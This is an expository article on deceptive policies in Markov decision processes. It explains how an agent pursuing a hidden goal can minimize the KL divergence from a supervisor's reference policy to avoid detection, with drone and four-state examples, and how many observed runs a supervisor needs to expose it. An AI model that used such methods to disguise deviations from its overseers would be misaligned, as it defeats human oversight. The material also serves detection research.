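# Deceptive policies under a supervisor's reference policy: minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence in Markov decision processes

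## The supervisor, the agent and the divergence between their path distributions

In control theory, a deceptive policy is a rule for choosing actions that serves an agent's own goal while producing behavior close to what a supervisor expects. The supervisor gives the agent a reference policy, the rule it expects the agent to follow, and watches the agent move through an environment. Because outcomes there are partly random, an agent with a different goal can make its deviations look like chance. In *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) formulated an optimization problem in which the agent keeps as close as possible to the expected behavior while still reaching its goal. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

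Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023) give an everyday example in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach*. A supervisor contracts a drone operator to survey an area and wants the drone to fly fast so that the survey is efficient. The operator would rather use a slower, safe mode that saves the battery and makes the drone last longer, but he doesn't want the supervisor to notice and fire him. So he tries to fly slowly somewhat more often than the supervisor intends without being noticed. The worked figures below use this example with invented numbers, and the calculations are not from any of the papers.

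### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the environment. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, a starting state s₀, and a probability P(s, a, q) that the process moves from state s to state q when the agent takes action a. This probability does not depend on earlier states or actions. Suppose the drone flies a route of several legs. Each state records which leg comes next and whether the drone finished the last one on time. Before each leg, the operator chooses fast or slow flight. Because of the wind, a fast leg ends on time with probability 0.8 and a slow leg with probability 0.5. Both the supervisor and the agent know these probabilities.

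A policy assigns a probability to each action whenever the agent has to choose. These probabilities may depend on the whole history of states and actions. For example, an operator who takes a slow leg only after two fast ones follows a history-dependent policy. In a stationary policy, the probabilities depend only on the current state. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2021), in *Deception in Supervisory Control*, assume a stationary reference policy but let the agent use any policy, including history-dependent ones.

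A path is one complete run of the process. Karabag and colleagues define it as an infinite sequence of states, while Patil and colleagues record states and actions up to a fixed final time T. The MDP and the policy determine the probability of every possible path, and these probabilities make up the path distribution. Throughout, R denotes the path distribution under the reference policy and Q the one under the agent's policy.

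It remains to say what the agent wants. In a reachability task, the path must enter a given set G of states at some time, with probability at least ν. If the drone operator secretly wanted pictures of a harbor, G would contain the positions above it. The agent's problem is then:

minimize D(Q‖R) over all policies, subject to Q(the path enters G) ≥ ν

where D(Q‖R) is the KL divergence. The supervisor sees states, so it also sees whether the drone flew over the harbor. The operator's excuse has to be that a drone under the reference policy would sometimes have drifted there too.

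Saving the battery is a matter of degree, so it is hard to express as a yes-or-no task. Patil and colleagues therefore assign a cost to each state and action, and their agent minimizes the expected total cost plus λ·D(Q‖R). The positive weight λ sets how much extra cost the agent accepts for a given reduction in divergence.

### What "supervisory control" means here

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the high-level regulation of a low-level controller, where a machine receives instructions and otherwise runs on its own. In the preprint of the 2019 paper, Karabag and colleagues list autonomous vehicles, multithreaded software and swarm robotics among the applications. The term has a stricter meaning in the theory of discrete-event systems, which treats a machine as a generator of sequences of events. There the supervisor intervenes directly by disabling certain events, so that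 the machine cannot produce them. In the probabilistic branch of that theory, the supervisor disables events at random, which gives every sequence of events a definite probability.

A reference policy also gives every path a definite probability, but, as Karabag and colleagues point out, the agent now carries out the random disabling and the supervisor only prescribes it. This makes deception possible, because the supervisor sees only the outcomes and not the probabilities the agent used to produce them.

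The 2019 paper, presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control that December, stated the tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "reach a, and after that reach b". The 2021 journal version uses reachability tasks, which still cover the earlier paper's tasks because a finite run can complete all of them. Adding to each state a record of how much of the task the agent has done turns the task into reaching a state whose record is complete. The journal version also proves that finding the best reference policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One sentence in the preprint gives the divergence in the opposite order, with the supervisor's distribution first, but the optimization problem there uses D(Q‖R), as in the journal.

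### The divergence, and when it is infinite

For two distributions over paths ξ, the KL divergence is

D(Q‖R) = Σ Q(ξ) · log( Q(ξ) / R(ξ) )

with the sum over all paths and the natural logarithm. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and R are equal. The logarithm in the formula is the log-likelihood ratio, on which the supervisor's best detection test rests, and the divergence is its average over the paths that the agent actually produces.

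Suppose the supervisor can see the drone's flight mode on a single leg. The reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to fast flight and 0.1 to slow flight, while the operator uses 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6·log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.311. The order of the policies matters, since exchanging them would give about 0.226.

It matters most where one of the probabilities is zero. A path that the agent never takes contributes nothing to the sum, however common it is under R. A path that the agent sometimes takes and that has probability zero under R makes the whole divergence infinite. An operator who always flies fast, against a reference policy with 0.9, has a divergence of only about 0.105. If the reference policy were always to fly fast, a single slow leg in a million would already make it infinite. (Patil and colleagues, whose states and controls are continuous, replace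 the sum by an integral and set the divergence to infinity when Q has no density with respect to R.)

Infinite divergence means that with some positive probability, possibly a tiny one, the supervisor sees something that could not have happened under the reference policy. The supervisor is therefore not sure to catch the agent. The formulation still rules out every policy with infinite divergence, even though an agent might reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk of certain exposure.

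Whether an agent can reach its goal at finite divergence is easy to check. Karabag and colleagues remove from the MDP every action that could cause a transition of probability zero under the reference policy, then check whether some policy in the reduced MDP still reaches G with probability ν. Patil and colleagues observe that in a deterministic environment, the agent can deviate at finite divergence only if the reference policy is random. They suggest that a supervisor might want a random policy to account for unmodeled dynamics, provide robustness, or encourage exploration.

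### The chain rule

The definition above ranges over whole paths, of which there may be astronomically many. The chain rule breaks the divergence into single steps. Suppose first that the supervisor sees both states and actions. The probability of a path under the agent's policy is a product with two factors for each step:

Q(path) = Π P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) · Q(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Q(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The reference policy gives the same product with R(aₜ | sₜ) in place of Q(aₜ | sₜ). In the ratio Q(path)/R(path), the factors P cancel, because the wind is the same whoever chooses the flight mode. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging each term over the action that the agent takes in state sₜ then gives the divergence between two action distributions, and the result is

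D(Q‖R) = E_Q [ Σ D( Q(· | sₜ) ‖ R(· | sₜ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1 and E_Q is the average over paths drawn from the agent's own distribution. In words, the total divergence is the expected sum of one-step divergences along the agent's own path.

The sum weights the divergence at each state by the probability that the agent's own policy reaches that state. Suppose the operator uses his probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first leg, and again on the second leg if the first ended late, but otherwise follows the reference policy. Under his policy the first leg ends late with probability 0.6·0.2 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.32, so the total divergence is 0.311 + 0.32·0.311, or about 0.411. Under the reference policy the drone would have been late with probability 0.23, but the sum does not use that figure.

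On infinite paths, the divergence can become infinite in a second way. If an operator on an endless route deviates by the same amount on every leg, each leg adds 0.311 to the divergence, so the total grows without limit even though no single leg contains anything impossible. The total can stay finite only if his deviations shrink toward zero.

Working state by state greatly reduces the computation. A route of 50 legs has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of on-time and late arrivals, about a quadrillion, but the operator has a decision to make in only 99 states. The one-step divergence in each of these states depends only on the agent's choice there, so the agent can plan backward by dynamic programming. It finds the best choice in each state on the last leg, then moves back one leg at a time, weighing the cost and divergence of each choice against the expected cost of everything after it. The agent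 can therefore choose an early deviation because it reduces the cost of later ones or makes them unnecessary.

In principle, this recursion solves the problem Patil and colleagues pose. With continuous states, however, it requires a value at every point of the state space, and the work grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so they use simulation instead. For reachability tasks, Karabag and colleagues describe a policy by its occupation measures, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. They also use the step-by-step form of the divergence to prove that the agent gains nothing from history-dependent policies. Whenever the divergence is finite, some stationary policy has the same expected number of visits to the states where the agent may deviate, and because KL divergence is convex, replacing varied choices in a state with their average cannot increase the divergence.

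### What the supervisor sees

The derivation so far assumed, as Patil and colleagues do, that the supervisor observes states and actions. In the model of Karabag and colleagues, the supervisor observes state transitions but not actions. It can tell whether the drone arrived late, but not whether the operator or the wind was responsible.

The chain rule still holds, with a different one-step divergence. Under a stationary policy, the probability of moving from s to q is now an average over the hidden actions:

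Q(q | s) = Σ P(s, a, q) · Q(a | s), summed over the actions a

R(q | s) is the corresponding probability of moving from s to q under the reference policy. The environment's probabilities no longer cancel because they are inside the sums. Each step therefore contributes the divergence between two distributions over the next state, D( Q(· | s) ‖ R(· | s) ), where the dot stands for the next state q. For infinite paths, Karabag and colleagues prove the formula for the first k steps and let k grow. If the total divergence is finite, it equals the limit.

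For the drone, the next leg ends on time with probability 0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.5 = 0.77 under the reference policy and 0.68 under the operator's. The KL divergence between these outcomes is about 0.021, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.311 for the same behavior when the supervisor can see the flight mode. It cannot exceed 0.311 because, by the data processing inequality from information theory, discarding part of an observation never increases the KL divergence. The two values are equal when the next state always reveals the action, as it would if fast legs always ended on time and slow ones always ended late.

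The two observation models differ most when the reference policy is always to fly fast. A supervisor who sees the flight mode can be certain of a deviation after one slow leg, so the operator's divergence is infinite. If the supervisor sees only arrivals, the probabilities compared are 0.8 and 0.68, and the divergence is about 0.040. It is finite because the wind could produce the same arrivals under the reference policy. Divergences computed under different observation models therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same exposure.

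The later paper *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the supervisor watches all the time. The supervisor sees the full state and action at some moments and nothing in between, and when the agent acts, it does not know whether the supervisor is watching.

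## A four-state example: the smallest deviation that achieves the agent's goal

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the agent's problem with an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The supervisor sees states but not actions, and the agent minimizes D(Q‖R) subject to reaching its target set G with probability at least ν.

Let p be the probability that a path enters G under the reference policy. If p is at least ν, the agent follows the reference policy and the divergence is zero. The problem is nontrivial only when p is smaller than ν.

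In that case, the best policy reaches G with probability exactly ν. Suppose a policy Q with finite divergence reached G with probability above ν. Before each run, the agent could choose at random, with small probability t, to follow the reference policy R instead. Because KL divergence is convex and R has zero divergence from itself, the new divergence would be at most (1 − t)·D(Q‖R). For small enough t, the agent would still reach G with probability at least ν, so Q would not be the best policy.

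The same coin toss shows that the path distributions available to the agent form a convex set. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions*, calls the member of a convex set with the smallest divergence from R the I-projection of R on that set. It is unique because the divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. The agent may still have several optimal policies, for example when two actions have identical effects, but they all produce the same path distribution.

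### Solving the example

The MDP has four states, s₀ to s₃. Every run starts in s₀, the only state with a choice of actions:

- β leads to s₃ with probability 0.1 and to s₁ or s₂ with the remaining 0.9, split into 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other.
- γ always leads to s₃.
- α always leads to the same one of s₁ and s₂.

After the first move, the process stays where it is forever, so the first move determines the whole path and D(Q‖R) has only three terms.

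The reference policy always takes β. The agent's goal is to reach s₃ with probability 0.2, twice as often as the supervisor expects. Always taking γ would leave only the path to s₃, so the divergence would be 1·log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, and the agent would reach s₃ five times as often as it needs to.

Suppose instead that the agent takes γ with probability g and β otherwise. It reaches s₃ with probability x = 0.1·(1 − g) + g = 0.1 + 0.9g. The probabilities of s₁ and s₂ both shrink by the factor 1 − g, so their two terms combine into one:

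D(Q‖R) = x·log(x/0.1) + 0.9·(1 − g)·log(1 − g)

The derivative with respect to g is 0.9·[log(x/0.1) − log(1 − g)], which is positive for every g above zero. The agent should therefore take γ as rarely as its goal allows. Setting 0.1 + 0.9g = 0.2 gives g = 1/9, or about 0.11, which leaves 8/9, or about 0.89, for β. The divergence is then

0.2·log(2) + 0.8·log(8/9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Karabag and colleagues round this to 0.04.

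| First move | Reference policy | Always γ | Best mix | Best mix divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To s₃ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.200 | 2 |
| To the likelier of s₁ and s₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.711 | 8/9 |
| To the less likely of s₁ and s₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.089 | 8/9 |

These numbers can be read as the extra bits needed to record the agent's runs, which is one of the reasons Karabag and colleagues give for choosing KL divergence. Suppose a clerk records many runs in a code that is as short as possible for the reference policy. If the agent always takes γ, the clerk needs about 3.3 extra bits per run. With the best mix, the clerk needs about 0.06 extra bits per run.

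The small figure depends on the supervisor not seeing actions. Since the reference policy never takes γ, the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

### A lower bound from two coin flips

The calculation above ignored α. Rather than trying every mix of three actions, one can find a lower bound that holds for every policy. It comes from the data-processing inequality, already used above for hidden actions. In its general form, for any function T of the path,

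D(Q‖R) ≥ D(T(Q)‖T(R))

where T(Q) is the distribution of the function's value when Q generates the path. The result is as old as the divergence itself. Kullback and Leibler proved a version of it in *On information and sufficiency* (1951).

Here, let T record only whether the path enters G. This turns each run into a coin flip, which comes up "success" with probability x under the agent's policy and p under the reference policy. The divergence between the two coins is

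d(x‖p) = x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

To see why D(Q‖R) can't be smaller, sort the paths into successes and failures. The probability of a successful path under Q is x times its probability among successful paths, and under R it is p times the corresponding probability. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts accordingly, and so does the one for failures. Adding everything up gives

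D(Q‖R) = d(x‖p) + x·D(successes) + (1 − x)·D(failures)

where D(successes) is the divergence between the two distributions of paths within the successful group, and D(failures) is the same for the failures. Neither can be negative. Since d(x‖p) grows as x rises above p, and x must be at least ν, it follows that

D(Q‖R) ≥ d(ν‖p)

For ν = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the bound is 0.2·log(2) + 0.8·log(8/9), or 0.0444. The best mix of β and γ has exactly this divergence, so no policy that uses α can improve on it.

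The formula also shows how much using α would increase the divergence. Suppose the agent takes β with probability 0.5, α with 0.35 and γ with 0.15. It still reaches s₃ with probability 0.2. The divergence is about 0.056 if α leads to the likelier of s₁ and s₂, and about 0.416 if it leads to the less likely one. The excess over 0.0444 comes from changing the proportions among the failures.

### How the best policy reweights the paths

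The bound holds with equality when both D(successes) and D(failures) are zero. The agent then multiplies the probability of every successful path by the same factor, ν/p, and the probability of every other path by (1 − ν)/(1 − p). In the example, these factors are 2 and 8/9. One of the two failure states is eight times as common as the other under both the reference policy and the agent's policy.

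The failed runs, taken alone, are distributed exactly as the supervisor expects, and so are the successful ones. Only the share of successes has changed. That share is therefore a sufficient statistic, which means that anyone who knows its value can forget the rest of the data, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The log-likelihood ratio of a run depends only on whether the run succeeded, so it is log(2) for every success and log(8/9) for every failure.

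In a larger MDP with several routes to the target, such an agent would raise the probability of every route, including slow and awkward ones, by the same factor. Favoring one route more than the reference policy does would give the supervisor more evidence of the deviation.

Karabag and colleagues also justify using KL divergence with Sanov's theorem, which describes how unlikely a long series of random draws is to look different from its source. Suppose an honest agent follows the reference policy for a large number n of runs and, by luck, reaches G in at least a fraction ν of them. The most likely mix of paths in those runs is the reweighted one, so the best deceptive agent in the four-state example imitates an honest agent that has been lucky. The probability of such luck shrinks roughly as exp(−n·D(Q‖R)).

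### When the agent cannot reweight the paths

Reweighting requires enough control over what happens next. To state the condition, suppose that a run ends once it enters G, and let h(q) be the average of the two factors over what would follow from state q under the reference policy:

h(q) = (ν/p)·(chance of success from q) + ((1 − ν)/(1 − p))·(chance of failure from q)

The reweighted distribution moves from s to q with probability R(q | s)·h(q)/h(s). The agent can reach the lower bound only if, in every state it visits, some mix of its actions produces these probabilities.

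The drone operator who secretly wants pictures of a harbor may not be able to attain the lower bound. Suppose that under the reference policy the drone passes a headland in one run out of five. From there the wind carries it over the harbor with probability 0.5, whatever the operator does, and on other routes it never gets there. This again gives p = 0.1 and, with ν = 0.2, a lower bound of 0.0444.

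The value of h is 1 at the start and 0.5·2 + 0.5·(8/9) = 13/9 at the headland. The reweighted drone would pass the headland with probability 0.2·(13/9), or about 0.29, and drift over the harbor from there with probability 0.5·2/(13/9), or about 0.69. The operator can choose the first probability but not the second, which depends on the wind. To reach the harbor in a fifth of his runs, he therefore has to pass the headland in two fifths of them. The divergence is then 0.4·log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6·log(0.6/0.8), or about 0.105, more than twice the bound. His deviation is detectable partly through his failures, because the drone passes the headland and misses the harbor in 20 percent of runs instead of the expected 10.

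This case also limits the argument from Sanov's theorem, which Karabag and colleagues state for the best deceptive policy in any MDP. A lucky streak may be one that no agent could produce on purpose, as when an honest operator has favorable winds. The probability that he reaches the harbor in a fifth of his runs shrinks at the rate 0.0444, not 0.105, and in that case his runs would look like the reweighted ones. The best deceptive policy matches the lucky streak only when it reaches the lower bound.

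A second MDP in the same paper shows how large the gap can become. Again there is a single choice between three actions, now with different effects:

| Action | To q₁ | To q₂ | To q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| γ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent must reach q₁ or q₂ with certainty, so it must take γ every time. If the reference policy always takes β, then p = 0.3 and the lower bound is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. The actual divergence is slightly higher, at 1.22, because β leads to q₁ and q₂ equally often and γ does not. If the reference policy always takes α, the lower bound falls to log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, but the actual divergence rises to 1.30. This is because α leads to q₁ four times as often as q₂, so an agent that mostly ends in q₂ is easier to distinguish from the reference policy.

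Karabag and colleagues point out that the gap grows without limit as the probability that α leads to q₂ shrinks. If that probability were 0.001, with the difference going to q₃, the bound would be about 1.14 and the divergence about 3.93.

Suppose the reference policy always takes β and the agent needs to reach q₁ or q₂ only half the time (ν = 0.5). It can then take α with probability 0.21, β with 0.53 and γ with 0.26. α's tendency toward q₁ offsets γ's tendency toward q₂, so each of the two states has probability 0.25 and the divergence equals the lower bound of about 0.087. The agent can match the lower bound in this way for ν up to about 0.73. Above that, no mix of the three actions meets the agent's goal while keeping q₁ and q₂ equally likely.

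### Why some randomness is necessary

If the reference policy and the environment are both deterministic, R gives probability 1 to a single path. An agent with finite divergence must follow that path every time. It may take different actions as long as the states stay the same, but then its divergence is zero and it reaches only states that the reference policy also reaches. If the path does not enter G, p is zero, and the term ν·log(ν/p) in the lower bound is infinite for any positive ν.

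The randomness that the agent exploits can come from the environment or from the reference policy. In the four-state example, the reference policy is deterministic and the agent relies on the random outcomes of β. If β always led to s₁, taking γ even occasionally would make the divergence infinite. But if the reference policy then took γ with probability 0.1, the agent could double that to 0.2, and the divergence would again be 0.0444. If the reference policy never reaches the target (p = 0), the agent can reach it only at infinite divergence, which is why a supervisor who knows the agent's goal in the four-state example would prescribe α.

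## How many observed runs expose the agent

An agent that keeps D(Q‖R) small still leaves a little evidence in every run, and that evidence accumulates across runs. Suppose the supervisor watches n runs. Each starts in s₀ and the agent uses the same policy every time, so the runs are independent draws from one path distribution. The supervisor must decide whether that distribution is R or Q. It can err by flagging an agent that followed the reference policy (a false alarm) or clearing one that did not (a miss).

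Assume for now that the supervisor knows Q and only has to find out whether the agent is using it. Patil and colleagues treat this as the worst case for the agent.

### The likelihood-ratio test

For observed paths ξ₁, …, ξₙ, the log-likelihood ratio is

Λ = Σ log( Q(ξᵢ) / R(ξᵢ) )

The supervisor chooses a threshold c and flags the agent if Λ is at least c. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

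In the four-state example, the best deceptive policy reaches s₃ with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Each run that ends in s₃ adds log(2), or about 0.693, to Λ, and every other run subtracts about 0.118. If k of the n runs end in s₃, then Λ ≈ 0.811k − 0.118n. The supervisor therefore flags the agent if too many runs end in s₃.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no other test with the same false-alarm rate, or a lower one, has fewer misses. To see why, let A be the set of records that the likelihood-ratio test flags, and B the set that some other test flags. Every record in A has a probability under Q of at least eᶜ times its probability under R. Every record outside A has less than that. Replacing B by A therefore gains at least eᶜ units of probability under Q for each unit it gains under R, and gives up less than eᶜ for each unit it gives up. Hence

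Q(A) − Q(B) ≥ eᶜ·( R(A) − R(B) )

If the other test has no more false alarms than the likelihood-ratio test, the right side is at least zero, so the likelihood-ratio test detects the deceptive agent at least as often as the other test.

The lemma identifies the best test, but *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) points out that it does not give the size of the errors. The KL divergence gives a first indication of their size. When the agent deviates, each run adds D(Q‖R) to Λ on average, so the expected value of Λ after n runs is n·D(Q‖R). When the agent is honest, each run adds −D(R‖Q) on average, with the distributions reversed.

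In the four-state example, D(Q‖R) is 0.0444 and D(R‖Q) is 0.1·log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.0367. After 100 runs, Λ averages 4.44 for the deceptive agent and −3.67 for the honest one. The standard deviations are 3.24 and 2.43, so the two distributions still overlap.

### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how fast one kind of error can shrink while the supervisor holds the other below a fixed limit. Let ε be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Let βₙ be the smallest miss rate that a test of n runs can have if its false-alarm rate is at most ε. Let αₙ be the smallest false-alarm rate that a test can have if its miss rate is at most ε. If both divergences are finite, then as n grows

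−(1/n)·log βₙ → D(R‖Q)

−(1/n)·log αₙ → D(Q‖R)

If the supervisor caps false alarms, misses shrink roughly as exp(−n·D(R‖Q)). If it caps misses, false alarms shrink roughly as exp(−n·D(Q‖R)). In each case, the capped error occurs under the distribution written first. The agent usually minimizes D(Q‖R), which determines how fast false alarms shrink when misses are capped.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) prove the first line. The second follows by swapping the names, and its proof has two halves. Here D stands for D(Q‖R), and δ is a small positive number.

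Suppose first that the supervisor flags the agent whenever Λ exceeds n(D − δ). If the agent deviates, Λ/n approaches D as n grows, by the law of large numbers, so the miss rate tends to zero. Each flagged record has probability Q·exp(−Λ) under R, which is less than Q·exp(−n(D − δ)). Summing these probabilities over all flagged records gives a false-alarm rate of at most exp(−n(D − δ)).

No test can do much better. If a test misses at most a fraction ε of deceptive agents, the records it flags have total probability at least 1 − ε under Q. For large n, nearly all of that probability is on records with Λ below n(D + δ). Each such record's probability under R is at least exp(−n(D + δ)) times its probability under Q, so the false-alarm rate is at least about (1 − ε)·exp(−n(D + δ)). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the best achievable false-alarm rate decays exponentially in n at rate D.

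The limit is the same whether the cap is 1 percent or 50 percent. It also stays the same if the cap tends to zero more slowly than exponentially, according to *Finite-Length Bounds on Hypothesis Testing Subject to Vanishing Type I Error Restrictions* (2021). A supervisor that wants both errors to shrink exponentially must accept lower rates. In the four-state example, if both errors are to shrink at the same rate, that rate is about 0.010 per run, less than a third of either divergence.

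MIT OpenCourseWare presents the lemma as a rule of thumb in which the number of observations needed is the logarithm of one over the desired error rate, divided by the divergence. In the four-state example, this gives log(100)/0.0444, or about 104 runs, for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and log(100)/0.0367, or about 126 runs, for a miss rate of 1 percent with false alarms capped.

An agent that always takes γ has a divergence of 2.30, and by the same rule, two runs are enough to expose it. The estimate is exact in this case. This agent always ends both runs in s₃, while an honest agent does so with probability 0.1², or 1 percent. A supervisor that flags exactly that outcome will therefore always catch this agent. With the optimal policy in the four-state example, exposing the agent takes about fifty times as many runs.

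### Exact errors after 100 runs

The rule of thumb keeps only the leading exponential term. In the four-state example, the test only counts visits to s₃, so the binomial distribution gives the exact error rates.

| Flag if s₃ occurs in 100 runs at least | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 29.7% | 1.3% |
| 15 times | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| 16 times | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| 18 times | 1.0% | 27.1% |
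| 20 times | 0.2% | 46.0% |

For n = 100, the first-order estimate of the false-alarm rate is exp(−4.44), or 1.2 percent. The supervisor can achieve one-sixth of that rate if it accepts catching just over half of deceptive agents, but the rate is six times the estimate if it must catch at least 90 percent. The first-order estimate of the miss rate is exp(−3.67), or 2.5 percent, but a supervisor that caps false alarms at 5 percent misses 12.9 percent of deceptive agents.

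Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, give the next term in the expansion. With misses capped at ε, it reads

−log αₙ = n·D(Q‖R) − z·√(n·V) + (terms that grow at most like log n)

where V is the variance of a single run's log-likelihood ratio under Q, and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 0.5, z is zero and the square-root term vanishes. For ε = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the term is about 4.16, which cancels nearly all of the 4.44 in front of it. The two terms alone would give a false-alarm rate of 75 percent, so at n = 100 the logarithmic terms matter too.

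To hold false alarms to 1 percent and misses to 10 percent, the supervisor needs about 160 runs, not 104. To hold both to 1 percent, it needs about 275. Halving the divergence roughly doubles the number of runs required, so the divergence is a good guide to how that number changes from one policy to another, but the formula is not reliable for the number itself.

### Whether minimizing D(Q‖R) minimizes detection

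Karabag and colleagues use this test to justify the agent's objective. Since the expected log-likelihood ratio is n·D(Q‖R), they conclude that the policy with the smallest divergence is, in expectation, the most likely to escape detection.

The claim is true for the four-state optimum, and one can prove more than the paper states. The optimum reaches the target with probability exactly ν and leaves all other proportions unchanged, so no test detects it better than counting successful runs. Any alternative policy must reach the target with probability at least ν. A test that counts successes flags an agent more often the more often it succeeds, so it catches the alternative at least as often as the optimum. Every alternative is therefore at least as easy to detect, for every number of runs and every cap on false alarms.

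The argument assumes that the agent can reweight the paths freely. In general, the probability of detection is the probability that Λ exceeds a threshold. This depends on the whole distribution of Λ, not just its average, so a policy with a lower average can still be more likely to be detected.

Suppose the supervisor can see the drone's flight mode, and the reference policy is to fly fast with probability 0.9 on each leg. One operator always flies fast to get home early. Another flies slowly on 30 percent of the legs to save the battery. The first has a divergence D(Q‖R) of 0.105 per leg and the second 0.154, so the first operator is better hidden under the agent's usual objective.

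Suppose the supervisor watches 29 legs and caps false alarms at 5 percent. An honest operator flies 29 fast legs in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent, so the supervisor can flag that record and stay under the cap. This catches the first operator every time. To catch the second operator, the supervisor has to flag records with seven or more slow legs, and it misses him in 19 percent of cases. The first operator is easier to catch because D(R‖Q) is larger for him. It is infinite for the first operator and 0.116 for the second.

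The ranking reverses if the supervisor caps misses at 50 percent. The supervisor can then flag the second operator at nine or more slow legs with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent, while its false-alarm rate against the first operator remains 4.7 percent.

Which divergence matters thus depends on which error concerns the supervisor. D(R‖Q) is relevant to an employer that may wrongly accuse at most one honest operator in twenty and wants to know how many dishonest ones get away. D(Q‖R) is relevant if the supervisor insists on catching most deceptive agents and wants to know how often an honest one will produce an equally suspicious record. This second case fits plausible deniability, which Karabag and colleagues also use to motivate their formulation, because a small D(Q‖R) makes an accusation hard to prove more than it keeps the agent from attracting suspicion.

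For small deviations the distinction hardly matters. If Q(ξ) is close to R(ξ) for every path, both divergences are approximately

½·Σ ( Q(ξ) − R(ξ) )² / R(ξ)

An agent that raises its success rate from 0.10 to 0.11 has D(Q‖R) = 0.000540 and D(R‖Q) = 0.000525, a difference of about 3 percent. If it raises the rate to 0.20 instead, the difference is 21 percent. For an agent that always takes γ, D(Q‖R) is 2.30 and D(R‖Q) is infinite, because an honest agent often visits states that this agent never visits. The two divergences differ most when the agent avoids something that the reference policy does regularly.

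### Bounds that hold for any number of runs

The Chernoff–Stein lemma is a statement about large n. There are also inequalities that hold for every n and every test, and they limit the sum of the two error rates. For n independent runs, one form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½·exp(−n·D(Q‖R))

Patil and colleagues cite this inequality to support the agent's objective. The proof uses m, the sum over all possible records of the smaller of the record's probabilities under Q and R. For each record, a test errs under either Q or R, so its error rates sum to at least m. The larger probabilities sum to 2 − m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m·(2 − m) is at least the square of Σ √(Q·R), and by Jensen's inequality, that square is at least exp(−n·D(Q‖R)). Since 2 − m is at most 2, m is at least ½·exp(−n·D(Q‖R)).

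Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a slightly stronger form, which one gets by solving for m instead of replacing 2 − m by 2:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √( 1 − exp(−n·D(Q‖R)) )

He compares it with the better-known Pinsker inequality, which gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √( n·D(Q‖R)/2 )

Pinsker's bound is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound when the total divergence n·D(Q‖R) is small. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives 1.594 as the crossover point with the stronger form of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. Above 2, Pinsker's bound is negative and rules nothing out, but the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays positive however large the divergence.

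After 10 runs in the four-state example, the total divergence is 0.444. The sum of the error rates is then at least 0.53 by Pinsker's inequality and at least 0.40 by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. The best test flags two or more visits to s₃, and its error rates sum to 0.64. After 100 runs, Pinsker's inequality gives no positive lower bound, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.006. The sum of the errors does not depend on which distribution comes first, so the supervisor or the agent can also use D(R‖Q), which raises the Bretagnolle–Huber bound to 0.013. The actual minimum is 0.153.

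The difference between the two inequalities matters most when the supervisor wants very low error rates. For error rates of at most 1 percent each, Bretagnolle–Huber gives a lower bound of 88 runs. Pinsker's inequality gives only 53, and its bound never exceeds 55, however low the desired rates. Canonne illustrates the same difference with the problem of telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. The number of tosses needed grows with the logarithm of one over the error rate, but Pinsker's inequality is too weak to prove this.

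Both inequalities give only a lower bound on the supervisor's errors, and the actual errors may be much larger, so neither inequality shows that an agent with a smaller divergence is harder to detect. For the drone operator who always flies fast, the bound after 29 legs is 2.4 percent and the smallest possible sum of the errors is 4.7 percent. For the operator with 30 percent slow legs, the bound is only 0.6 percent, but the smallest possible sum is 15.7 percent.

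### When the supervisor does not know Q

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows exactly which policy to look for. In practice, the supervisor knows the reference policy because it wrote it, but the agent will not reveal its own policy.

The supervisor can sometimes use the best possible test without knowing the agent's exact policy. Suppose the supervisor in the four-state example suspects that the agent wants to reach s₃ but does not know how often it succeeds. For every success rate above 0.1, the log-likelihood ratio of the reweighted policy rises with the number of successes. The supervisor can therefore set the threshold from R alone, for instance at 16 successes in 100 runs for a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. This test is the best possible one at that rate against all these policies, but the supervisor needs to know the agent's goal to construct it.

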